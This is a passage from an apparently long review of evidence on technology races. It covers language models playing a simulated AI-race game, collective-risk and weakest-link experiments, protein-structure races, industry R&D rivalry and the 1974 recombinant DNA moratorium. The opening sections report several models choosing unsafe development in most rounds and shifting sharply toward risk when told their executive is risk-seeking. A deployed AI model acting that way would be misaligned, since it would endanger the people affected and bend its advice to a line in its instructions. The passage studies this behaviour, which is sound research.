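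GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54 percent of the time, almost as often as people, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues measured how much each fact about the race helped to predict the next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the companies had the most weight. Only Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in the weight of the rival's last move, at 51 percent, although it was unsafe far less often.

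People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of all the records into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and in each of them both companies played safe in the first round. Replacing a group of people with copies of one model would therefore remove most of the variety, which matters because unusual players may decide the outcome of a race.

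It is also unclear whether the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race in only 37 percent of questions, updated it in 22 percent and calculated expected earnings in 17 percent. Its choices also depended on the story, even when the rules were the same. It never chose the unsafe option when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories. Larger models may do better, but one cannot tell from their choices alone.

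Instructions about character influenced the models' choices much more than people's own attitudes influenced theirs. When Pham and colleagues described a model's company executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company lets a model advise on strategy, a line in the model's instructions could therefore affect the advice more than the actual danger does.

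### More than two companies

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also raced in groups of three, four and five. Neither became steadily less safe as the group grew, although the previous section showed that unsafe development is more tempting in larger groups. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time in groups of three, 27 percent in groups of four and 22 percent in groups of five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time in all three group sizes.

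These numbers don't isolate the effect of adding rivals, because the earnings in each round also changed with group size. Each group size also had only ten races per model and risk level. The companies share 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and each safe company pays a cost of 1. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 per round in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five, not counting the prize.

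In the larger races, GPT-5-nano with no instruction about character was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead or tied for it, and 33 percent when it was last. With an instruction to favour risk, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because companies that are often unsafe get ahead, and so make up more of the leaders. The same process makes the human results on position hard to interpret.

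### Other dilemmas with higher stakes

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 language models on single decisions instead of whole races. They turned their matched risks into 1,535 short stories and asked each model to choose for both sides. In one story, the model is a defence minister who must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice.

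In the 490 stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, which Cobben and colleagues consider typical of capability races, the models chose the cooperative outcome 47 percent of the time on average, but they differed widely. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 percent of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. The average was higher in chicken, at 77 percent, where a collision is catastrophic for both sides. In the stag hunt, which Cobben and colleagues associate with the adoption of safe practices, it was 57 percent, even though joint cooperation is an equilibrium in that game. These scores come from stories on many subjects besides technology races, such as elections and medicine.

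Much of the cooperation came from the stories, since the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91 percent of the time when they saw only the payoffs of the same prisoner's dilemmas. Labels may also have influenced the human players, whose buttons said SAFE and UNSAFE. Neither experiment shows how often people or models would cooperate if the choice came up as an ordinary decision about a product launch.

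Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the outcome. Across all the games and six of the models, a trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62 percent. Agreements sometimes made the outcome worse. In chicken, both sides went straight ahead in 6 percent of cases without any agreement, in 26 percent after an exchange of messages and in 38 percent with a contract. A model that was told the other side would give way often went ahead itself, which is the best response in chicken. A promise of restraint can therefore lead a rival to race if that rival would rather be the only one racing.

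### Role-play with experts

Role-play games are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies and decide over several simulated years what to build and whom to work with. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years. They describe races as destabilising and report that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was another recurring theme.

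These games allow theft, diplomacy and surprise crises, so they can reveal moves that experiments with payoff tables rule out. They cannot show how often such moves would happen. The games had no comparison group, the facilitators partly shaped the events they later described, and the players did not bear the real consequences of losing. An agreement reached in a game is evidence that people can think of one under pressure, but not that companies would sign it.

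### A private loss is not a shared disaster

In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han studied, a rival's carelessness could not harm a careful player. They list this among the study's limits, and it affects what readers can conclude from the results about a technology that endangers everyone.

If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is unsafe in every round, a player does better by losing on purpose. A player that starts safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps its earnings from the rounds, which average 16.6. A player that is unsafe from the start ties for first place but also faces the setback, so it expects only 6.8. The better choice reverses if the winner's setback would destroy both companies and tied companies would face a single setback between them. Staying behind would then be worth only 1.7, while matching the rival would still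 be worth 6.8.

A shared disaster also makes joint unsafe development harder to escape. If the risk is private, joint unsafe development stops being an equilibrium above a risk of 92.1 percent, because a player then does better by being safe alone. It remains an equilibrium at any shared risk p below 100 percent, because a lone safe player would get 5.4(1 − p) but could get 68(1 − p) by joining the race. At a risk of 90 percent, a player does better by being safe only if it sees at least a 12 percent chance that its rival will be safe, compared with 3 percent when the risk is private.

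The threshold for joint safety is 0.515 in both versions, so two players who trust each other would still have reason to be safe. People might also behave differently when their choices can ruin somebody else. They may be less willing to gamble with a stranger's £2 than with their own, or may hope that the stranger will be the careful one.

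## Laboratory groups that face a shared loss

In the race experiments of the previous section, a careless player could ruin only itself. In other experiments, a whole group has to avoid a shared loss, with nobody to enforce an agreement. Most of the researchers had climate change in mind, but developers whose restraint protects everyone face a similar problem.

### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, the players faced a 90, 50 or 10 percent risk of losing everything they had left.

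The table compares a player's expected earnings if everyone pays €20 and if nobody pays anything.

| Risk if the target is missed | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

Players in the bottom row earned more on average by accepting the risk, so their failure to reach the target was not a mistake. At 50 percent, average earnings are the same whether players pay or not. Only the top row shows a failure of collective action, since half the groups missed the target even though reaching it would have left every member five times as well off as if nobody had paid.

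Each player has an incentive to let others pay. If one player gives nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each, and the free rider keeps €40. But if too many players count on this, the group misses the target and nearly everyone loses.

### When the group knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether groups do better when they know exactly how much they must contribute. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

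Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its giver €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to that player, though it returns €0.50 to the group as a whole. With the loss, a player's best choice depends on what the others give. Suppose the other nine players each give 15 chips. Giving 15 chips would cost the tenth player €6. Giving none would save that €6 but lose €0.75 in chip payments and another €15 because the group would fall short, so the tenth player does best by giving 15 too. If nobody else gives anything, the player does best by giving nothing, because one player cannot reach 150 alone. The game is now a stag hunt, in which players only have to be confident enough that the others will give their share. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, compares this to an agreement that nature enforces.

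An uncertain threshold brings the dilemma back. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the risk of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a costly chip returns €0.20 to its giver and €2 to the group. The group does best by contributing all 200 chips, which leaves each player with €30. But no player gains by buying a costly chip, and if all players follow their own interest and give nothing, each gets €16.

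Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss may be anything from €10 to €20, even the smallest possible loss is more than the €6 a free rider saves.

| What the players knew | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
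| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | None of 10 |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | None of 10 |

Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed more than groups with a known threshold but gave about half as much. They still gave more than the zero expected of self-interested players, and many players contributed exactly their ten cheap chips. The lowest possible threshold was 100, so giving the average of 77 did not reduce a group's risk. Four of the twenty groups gave enough to reduce the risk of the loss, to between 80 and 93 percent, but all four still suffered it.

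In both groups that knew the threshold but failed to reach it, one player gave far less than they had pledged. Only two of the 200 players who knew the threshold did this, but a group that aims for exactly 150 has no margin for even one. At that rate, about 40 percent of groups of fifty would include at least one such player.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

The same reasoning shows how precisely players must know the threshold. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, each chip in that range lowers the giver's expected loss by €15/w. With the €0.05 payment, a costly chip is worth giving only if w is at most 15/0.95, or 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges both narrower and wider than this.

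| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss. Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups and therefore don't independently confirm those results.

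The line's position depends on the size of the loss. In this game, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make full contributions an equilibrium even for the range from 100 to 200. Developers who expect an enormous disaster might therefore hold back even if they don't know exactly where the danger starts. These experiments did not test losses that large.

Uncertainty is not always this destructive when players can watch one another over several rounds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Groups gave $119 on average when they knew the threshold was $120, and $101 when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Contributions did not rise significantly when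 the new range was $84 to $156, but they averaged $124 when it was $108 to $132. The researchers ran the groups with a known threshold last instead of assigning groups to that condition at random, so comparisons with those groups are less reliable than comparisons among the others.

A larger experiment from the same team found that groups may miss a threshold even when they know what it is. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played online in groups of five. Each had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 apiece, and would lose 90 percent of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. All 25 groups that needed 100 tokens reached the threshold, but only 64 percent of the 25 groups that needed 150 did.

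A higher target makes cooperation less rewarding and riskier. With a target of 100, a player who pays their full share keeps 20 tokens if the group succeeds and 2 if it fails. With a target of 150, they keep 10 or 1. With either target, a player who pays nothing keeps 4 if the group fails. Suppose each player had to choose once between paying their full share and paying nothing. A player would do better to pay if they saw at least an 11 percent chance that everyone else would pay when the target is 100, or a 33 percent chance when it is 150. Developers may likewise manage a short pause that loses them little business but not one that loses them most of it, even if they agree exactly on the danger.

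When the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens, 28 percent of groups reached 150. But groups facing a threshold between 50 and 150 gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100, contrary to earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues suspect that their range was narrow enough for groups to cope with.

Some groups received a warning halfway through that the threshold was between 145 and 155, not between 50 and 150 as they had believed. These groups gave much more afterwards, but only 36 percent reached 150, which is not significantly better than 28 percent. The warning left them little room to catch up, because a group could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 50 by then needed the maximum from every player in every remaining round.

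### The least careful member decides

In a weakest-link game, unlike the games above, no player can make up for any part of another's shortfall. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the lowest effort in the group set the benefit for everyone. In the main version, a player earned $0.60 plus $0.20 for each unit of the lowest effort, minus $0.10 for each unit of their own effort.

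Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Nobody gains by undercutting the others, since a player who chooses 6 while the rest choose 7 earns $1.20. But a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Any of the seven levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it.

Groups of about fifteen players ended up at an effort of 1, the worst equilibrium, while most pairs that stayed together for the whole experiment reached 7, the best one. Group size matters for the same reason as in the first section's ten-developer stag hunt. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a player in a pair would need to be 50 percent sure that the other would choose 7 to justify choosing it too. A player in a group of fifteen would need to be 95 percent sure of each of the others, if they choose independently. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation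 of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes this pattern, which the usual refinements of equilibrium theory do not explain, to uncertainty about what others will do.

Developers are in a similar position if the danger depends only on the frontier, because the least restrained developer determines the risk for all of them. Turning a dilemma into a coordination problem therefore helps less than Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest, unless the group is small or its members can talk to each other.

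### What talking achieves

Barrett and Dannenberg let every group exchange proposals and pledges, so their results cannot show how much the exchange helped. Tavoni and colleagues (2011) compared groups with and without pledges. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, groups of six had ten rounds to reach a known contribution threshold. For the first three rounds, the computer made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing, which left the second three richer. In groups that could not communicate, the richer players mostly went on giving less. Players in other groups could announce before rounds 4 and 7 how much they intended to give in total, and these groups were much more likely to avoid the loss. Richer players used the pledges to show that they would make up the difference, and poorer players trusted them enough to keep paying.

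A comparison across experiments also suggests that communication helps. At a 90 percent risk, a player in Milinski and colleagues' game has the same expected earnings as one in the online game with a target of 100, if a token counts as a euro. Half of the groups succeeded in Milinski and colleagues' game, where players could not make pledges, and all succeeded in the online game, where they could. The experiments also differ in group size, participants and the form of the loss, so pledges may not explain the whole difference.

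*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that cooperative players who could share their mood and expectations were better at persevering after their group had fallen behind. Free riders did not change their behaviour, so the groups succeeded because the cooperative players gave more. This works when some members can make up for what others withhold, but it could not help a group in a weakest-link game.

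The reliability of a pledge also depends on the incentives behind it. Barrett and Dannenberg's players used pledges to announce their own plans when they knew the threshold, and to encourage others to give when they didn't. In the online experiment, the pledges players made before the first round did not predict how much their group would give, but those they made halfway through did. By then the players had seen five rounds of one another's behaviour. Rivals may likewise learn more from a developer's promise to pause if the developer renews it after they have had a chance to check its conduct.

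### A fund is not a race

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) examined 165 studies of this kind in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. More than half used only students, about half of the games had fewer than 200 participants, and only 17 studies let players communicate. The stakes were usually small. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall.

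Players in most of the experiments above also start with the same money and face the same loss, while real developers differ in both. When researchers make players unequal, the players also have to agree on fair shares. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023), for example, found that poorer players contributed a disproportionate amount.

Players in these games cooperate by paying money into a fund, whereas a developer cooperates by not doing something profitable. Martin and colleagues cite tentative evidence that groups find it harder to reach a target when players can also take money out of the fund. They also cite two studies in which cooperation in such games poorly predicted whether people would pay to reduce real carbon emissions.

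The most important thing these games omit from a technology race is a prize for being ahead. A free rider in them saves its contribution but takes nothing from the others. With a known threshold of 150, a player who gives nothing while the others give 15 chips each ends up €9.75 worse off. If Barrett and Dannenberg had offered a €10 prize to any player who gave less than everyone else, that would have been enough to make this player defect.

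If the threshold were known and missing it also destroyed the prize, nobody would be tempted to defect for the prize, because a lone defector would always cause the loss. With an uncertain threshold, a defector might avoid the loss and keep the prize. A race could therefore make uncertainty about the danger even more damaging than it was in these experiments.

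## Measured races in science and industry

In an experiment, researchers can set the prize and tell every player how dangerous haste is, but in real races they have to infer both from records, and most developers keep their progress secret. Structural biology is one of the few fields with an objective measure of how carefully people worked, and it provides the most detailed evidence on whether competitors cut corners.

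### Races to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Nearly all journals and funders require them to deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of research. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein.

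| What they measured | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Potential | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein |
| Competition | Whether a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public |
| Speed | Time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure |
| Quality | An index of how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them and how many bond angles are implausible |

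The archive checks every structure with the same software, so scientists cannot exaggerate the quality of their own work. The measure of speed, however, leaves out the time spent growing the crystal, which is often the longest step.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Teams took about two and a half months (11 percent) less to finish the high-potential structures. The quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, equivalent to a fall from the middle of a normal distribution to about the bottom quarter.

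Controlling for protein size reduces the quality gap by only about 10 percent, so the gap does not seem to arise mainly because important proteins are larger and therefore harder to solve. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, so it does not seem to be fully explained by careless scientists choosing the most prominent projects. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

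### Scientists with less reason to hurry

Size is only part of what makes a protein difficult to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists with less to gain from being first. Structural-genomics groups, which are large programmes that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If important proteins were harder to solve for some hidden reason, these groups' work on them should also be worse.

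The table shows how high-potential structures differed from low-potential ones in each kind of laboratory.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality on proteins of low potential, and a gap appeared only as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute the differences in the last column to competition. They consider the quality estimate conservative because structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority, in which case competition would explain part of the decline in those groups' quality too.

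The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both kinds of laboratory, which may not be true because they choose different proteins. A programme seeking broad coverage can drop a difficult target for an easier one, while a laboratory seeking a famous result may persist and publish a rough structure. In that case, some of the 0.39 would reflect the choice of protein.

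In a more direct test, structures that turned out to be in a race were no worse than the rest, after controlling for size. Hill and Stein explain this by saying that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and whether a rival finishes at the same time is partly luck. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are more likely to be in a race because of their medical uses (by 3.3 percentage points), but they are slightly smaller on average. Scientists are estimated to spend about two months less on them and to produce structures 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This supports the explanation only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality. If the estimate is scaled up to compare a certain race with no chance of one, it implies a fall in quality of seven standard deviations, which is too large to take literally. It makes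 more sense if scientists' fear of a race rises much faster than the number of actual races.

Hill and Stein varied the perceived threat of a rival in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that another team was almost certainly doing the same work and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on a six-item list. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the most demanding items, such as repeating the main experiment.

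The answers were similar in a larger survey of 8,237 scientists, most of them in other fields. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and lowered the quality score in most. Only about 8 percent of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and people may not admit to planning careless work. But each scientist saw a randomly assigned version, so the protein's difficulty cannot explain the difference.

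### What haste costs

Rushing does harm because the first team's work is expensive to improve. Later structures of the same proteins close about three quarters of the quality gap, but a better structure usually needs a new crystal and new data, so the second team pays most of the cost again. Assuming a structure costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Under other assumptions about the cost of a structure, the range widens to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

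The higher figures are doubtful. The broadest count contains 54,816 repeats, of which roughly 34,000 did not improve on the original. The calculation also treats every repeat as a result of racing, although scientists with better equipment might have redone some structures that nobody had rushed. But it leaves out the harm from waiting for a better structure. The first improvement takes 3.1 years on average, and about 35 percent of ordinary laboratories' first structures are too coarse for drug design by one common standard. A team that rushes may therefore publish a few months sooner but leave drug developers waiting years for a structure they can use.

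Structural biologists once had an informal rule that limited this waste. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. Everyone could compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain stage where extra attempts are useful, and the successful team could then work carefully. The rule became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists now hide what they are working on. This fits the theory that larger groups find it harder to maintain restraint without an enforcer, although the shrinking supply of proteins may have mattered just as much.

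### The price of coming second

The patent-race models assume that the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what a losing team of scientists gets. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams had deposited the same structure before either result became public. About 5 percent of all projects were in such a race.

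The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 percent of the pair's total. It was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Five years later, the losing scientists were about 6 percent less likely to still be depositing structures, and their later work received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer for novices.

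These differences would be misleading if better teams usually won, but Hill and Stein found that the winner was hard to predict from experience or reputation, and they controlled for what they could observe. A more important limit is that both teams had finished their work before either result came out. Journals rarely accepted a paper if a rival had published before the team submitted it to a top journal, so teams beaten earlier may lose more.

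Scientists greatly overestimate the danger of losing a race to publish. In a survey of 822 of them, the average estimate of the chance of losing between submission and publication was 27 percent, while data from the archive suggest 3 percent. They expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations, but the measured penalty was 21 percent. Their estimates imply an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations (the chance multiplied by the penalty), while the measured figures imply 0.6 percent. The survey described a particular situation, but the scientists' answers were also too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared them with the most similar real projects.

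Part of the haste may therefore come from a false belief, which better information could correct, unlike the haste in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Leaders and followers in disk drives

Companies compete for sales instead of citations, and an established leader already has sales to lose. Lerner (1997) studied manufacturers of computer disk drives in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*. Their products can be ranked by storage density, and the company with the densest drive could take a large share of the market, according to *Is AI like disk drives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

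Lerner found that companies trailing the leader in this ranking innovated more than the leader did, after controlling for technological opportunity, access to finance and companies entering or leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers and at times when there were many entrants, two cases where rivalry should matter less. This is some evidence that competition produced the pattern, because a purely technical advantage of being behind should have helped in those cases too.

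A leader may hold back a new product because it would take sales from its old one, an effect economists call cannibalization. Suppose a new drive would earn 100 for whichever company introduced it. A leader that earns 60 from its current drive would gain only 40, while a follower that earns 20 would gain 80. The leader has a stronger reason to introduce the drive if it expects to lose most of its sales to the follower by waiting.

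Igami (2013) estimated how strong these two motives were between 1981 and 1998. He built a model of the industry in which each company plans ahead and accounts for its rivals' plans, and fitted it to the record of who innovated and when. Established companies had a large cost advantage and strong reasons to act before newcomers, yet they innovated later. Cannibalization explains at least 51 percent of the delay. This estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but cannibalization is a plausible explanation for what Lerner found.

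Being behind may also make progress easier, because a follower can copy what has worked for the leader. A company that takes the lead with a large improvement may need time before it can make another, even if it ignores its rivals. Lerner's controls reduce these problems but cannot remove them.

How small companies use their innovations also depends on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tested a model of several product generations on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small companies sold their own innovations when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one, but licensed them to others in mature generations, where the leaders tended to stay ahead. A follower's innovation therefore does not necessarily displace the leader. Many companies that were behind kept innovating, which fits poorly with the patent-race theory that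 any small lead makes followers give up.

### Drug companies and their rivals' budgets

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested the prediction that companies overinvest in research when the winner takes everything. They obtained internal records from ten large pharmaceutical companies, broken down by research programme, which let them compare what different companies spent on the same kind of disease.

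Drug companies often increase their research spending on a disease at the same time, but they could all be responding to a scientific breakthrough rather than to one another. Once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for such common causes, a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals'. Companies also tended to have more success when their rivals did, the opposite of what a simple patent race predicts. The results fit a race for a single prize less well than a field in which companies learn from one another.

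The finding is limited to ten large companies, which may not behave like small ones that depend on a single drug. Cockburn and Henderson also received part of their funding from four pharmaceutical companies. Several companies can sell different drugs for the same disease, so the winner rarely takes the whole market. A company also cannot react each year to spending that its rivals keep secret. It may instead budget for the competition it expects, which would raise spending across the industry without making one company's budget follow another's.

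### Private and social returns

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated spillovers from business stealing in data on listed American companies from 1981 to 2001.

Companies with similar technologies do not always sell competing products, so Bloom and colleagues could separate the effects of spillovers from those of business stealing. For each company, they added up other companies' research in two ways, one giving more weight to companies with similar patents and the other to companies that sold in the same markets. As expected, research by companies with similar technology raised a company's productivity and market value through spillovers, while research by its product rivals lowered its market value through business stealing.

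Companies with similar technology may also prosper together because of the same scientific advance. To help rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. If a tax change leads one company to do more research and companies with similar technology then do better, a shared scientific advance is a less likely explanation.

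Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that an extra $100 of research produced about $21 a year for the company that paid for it (a private return of 21 percent) and about $55 for the economy as a whole (a social return of 55 percent). The private return includes sales taken from rivals, which the social return leaves out, but the knowledge spillovers to other companies were much larger than those sales. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data into the 2010s and found that the social return was about four times the private one. For publicly funded research, Cockburn and Henderson cite older estimates of a 25 to 40 percent return.

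One objection is that companies may pay for some of the measured spillovers. If a company licenses its neighbour's invention, the inventor already receives part of the benefit, and the gap between private and social returns is smaller than it looks. The estimates also cover what companies produce and sell, so they would miss most of the harm from a dangerous technology. A social return of 55 percent is therefore a reason to want more research on average, but not more of a project that might cause a disaster.

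It also does not conflict with the evidence from structural biology, because an economy can do too little research overall while scientists rush the projects that bring the most fame.

### Which decisions rivals affect

The evidence that developers respond to rivals they only suspect is stronger than the evidence that they change course after learning what a known rival has done. Most of the scientists who lost a race did not know they were in one until the other team published, so they could not have reacted to its progress. Fear of such a rival still led scientists in the survey to plan to finish six months sooner.

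News of an actual rival may have the opposite effect. In Hill and Stein's records, teams that learned they had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that learned only afterwards. They tended to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does, so that their paper offered something new. Part of the difference may arise because slow teams are more likely to lose before they finish. These teams could still publish something worthwhile after losing priority, whereas a company whose rival had won the whole market might have no reason to continue.

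Competition seems to affect how fast rivals work more than how much they spend. On average, about 4.75 scientists worked on the structure of each of the highest-potential proteins, compared with 4.5 for the lowest. Drug companies' budgets hardly followed their rivals', and Bloom and colleagues found only weaker evidence that companies spend more on research when their product rivals do. Companies commit staff and equipment for years when they set a budget, whereas a scientist can quickly decide to skip a repeat experiment. Developers who want to know whether a rival is cutting corners would therefore learn more from its testing than from its budget.

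## Voluntary pauses in biology

Biologists have occasionally stopped their work and asked everyone else to stop too, unlike the scientists in the protein races, who hurried because they feared rivals they could not see. The four best-known cases differ in how much the scientists gave up by waiting and in who could have forced them to wait.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working with genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg had no plans to put them there, but he couldn't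 be sure his staff were safe, so he held off.

Other laboratories kept going, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution about inserting other animal DNA, and conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

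The eleven signatories included Berg, Cohen and Boyer, who were among the people best placed to go ahead. In a stag hunt, a leader that visibly pauses first can lead the others to pause too. The leaders also gave up little. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method that November, during the pause. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company was losing sales.

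Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's profile of Berg describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Although nobody inspected laboratories to check, the claim is plausible because a scientist could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would expose the breach. Someone could have worked in secret and published after the pause, but at first nobody knew when it would end.

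The pause ended after seven months. In February 1975, Berg and his fellow organisers brought about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most participants agreed to resume the work under strict safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, issued guidelines in July 1976. These required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous work. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing its money.

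Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers defined the problem as a technical one of containment, which kept control in researchers' hands. Congress never passed a law on the subject. If the scientists wanted to avoid one, they had a selfish reason to pause, which makes their restraint easier to explain but less likely to recur where there is no threat of legislation.

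James Watson, who had signed the appeal, later dismissed the hazard as imaginary. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, but nobody had that experience in 1974, and the pause did little harm. Berg credited the early caution with some of the field's later success.

### Bird flu

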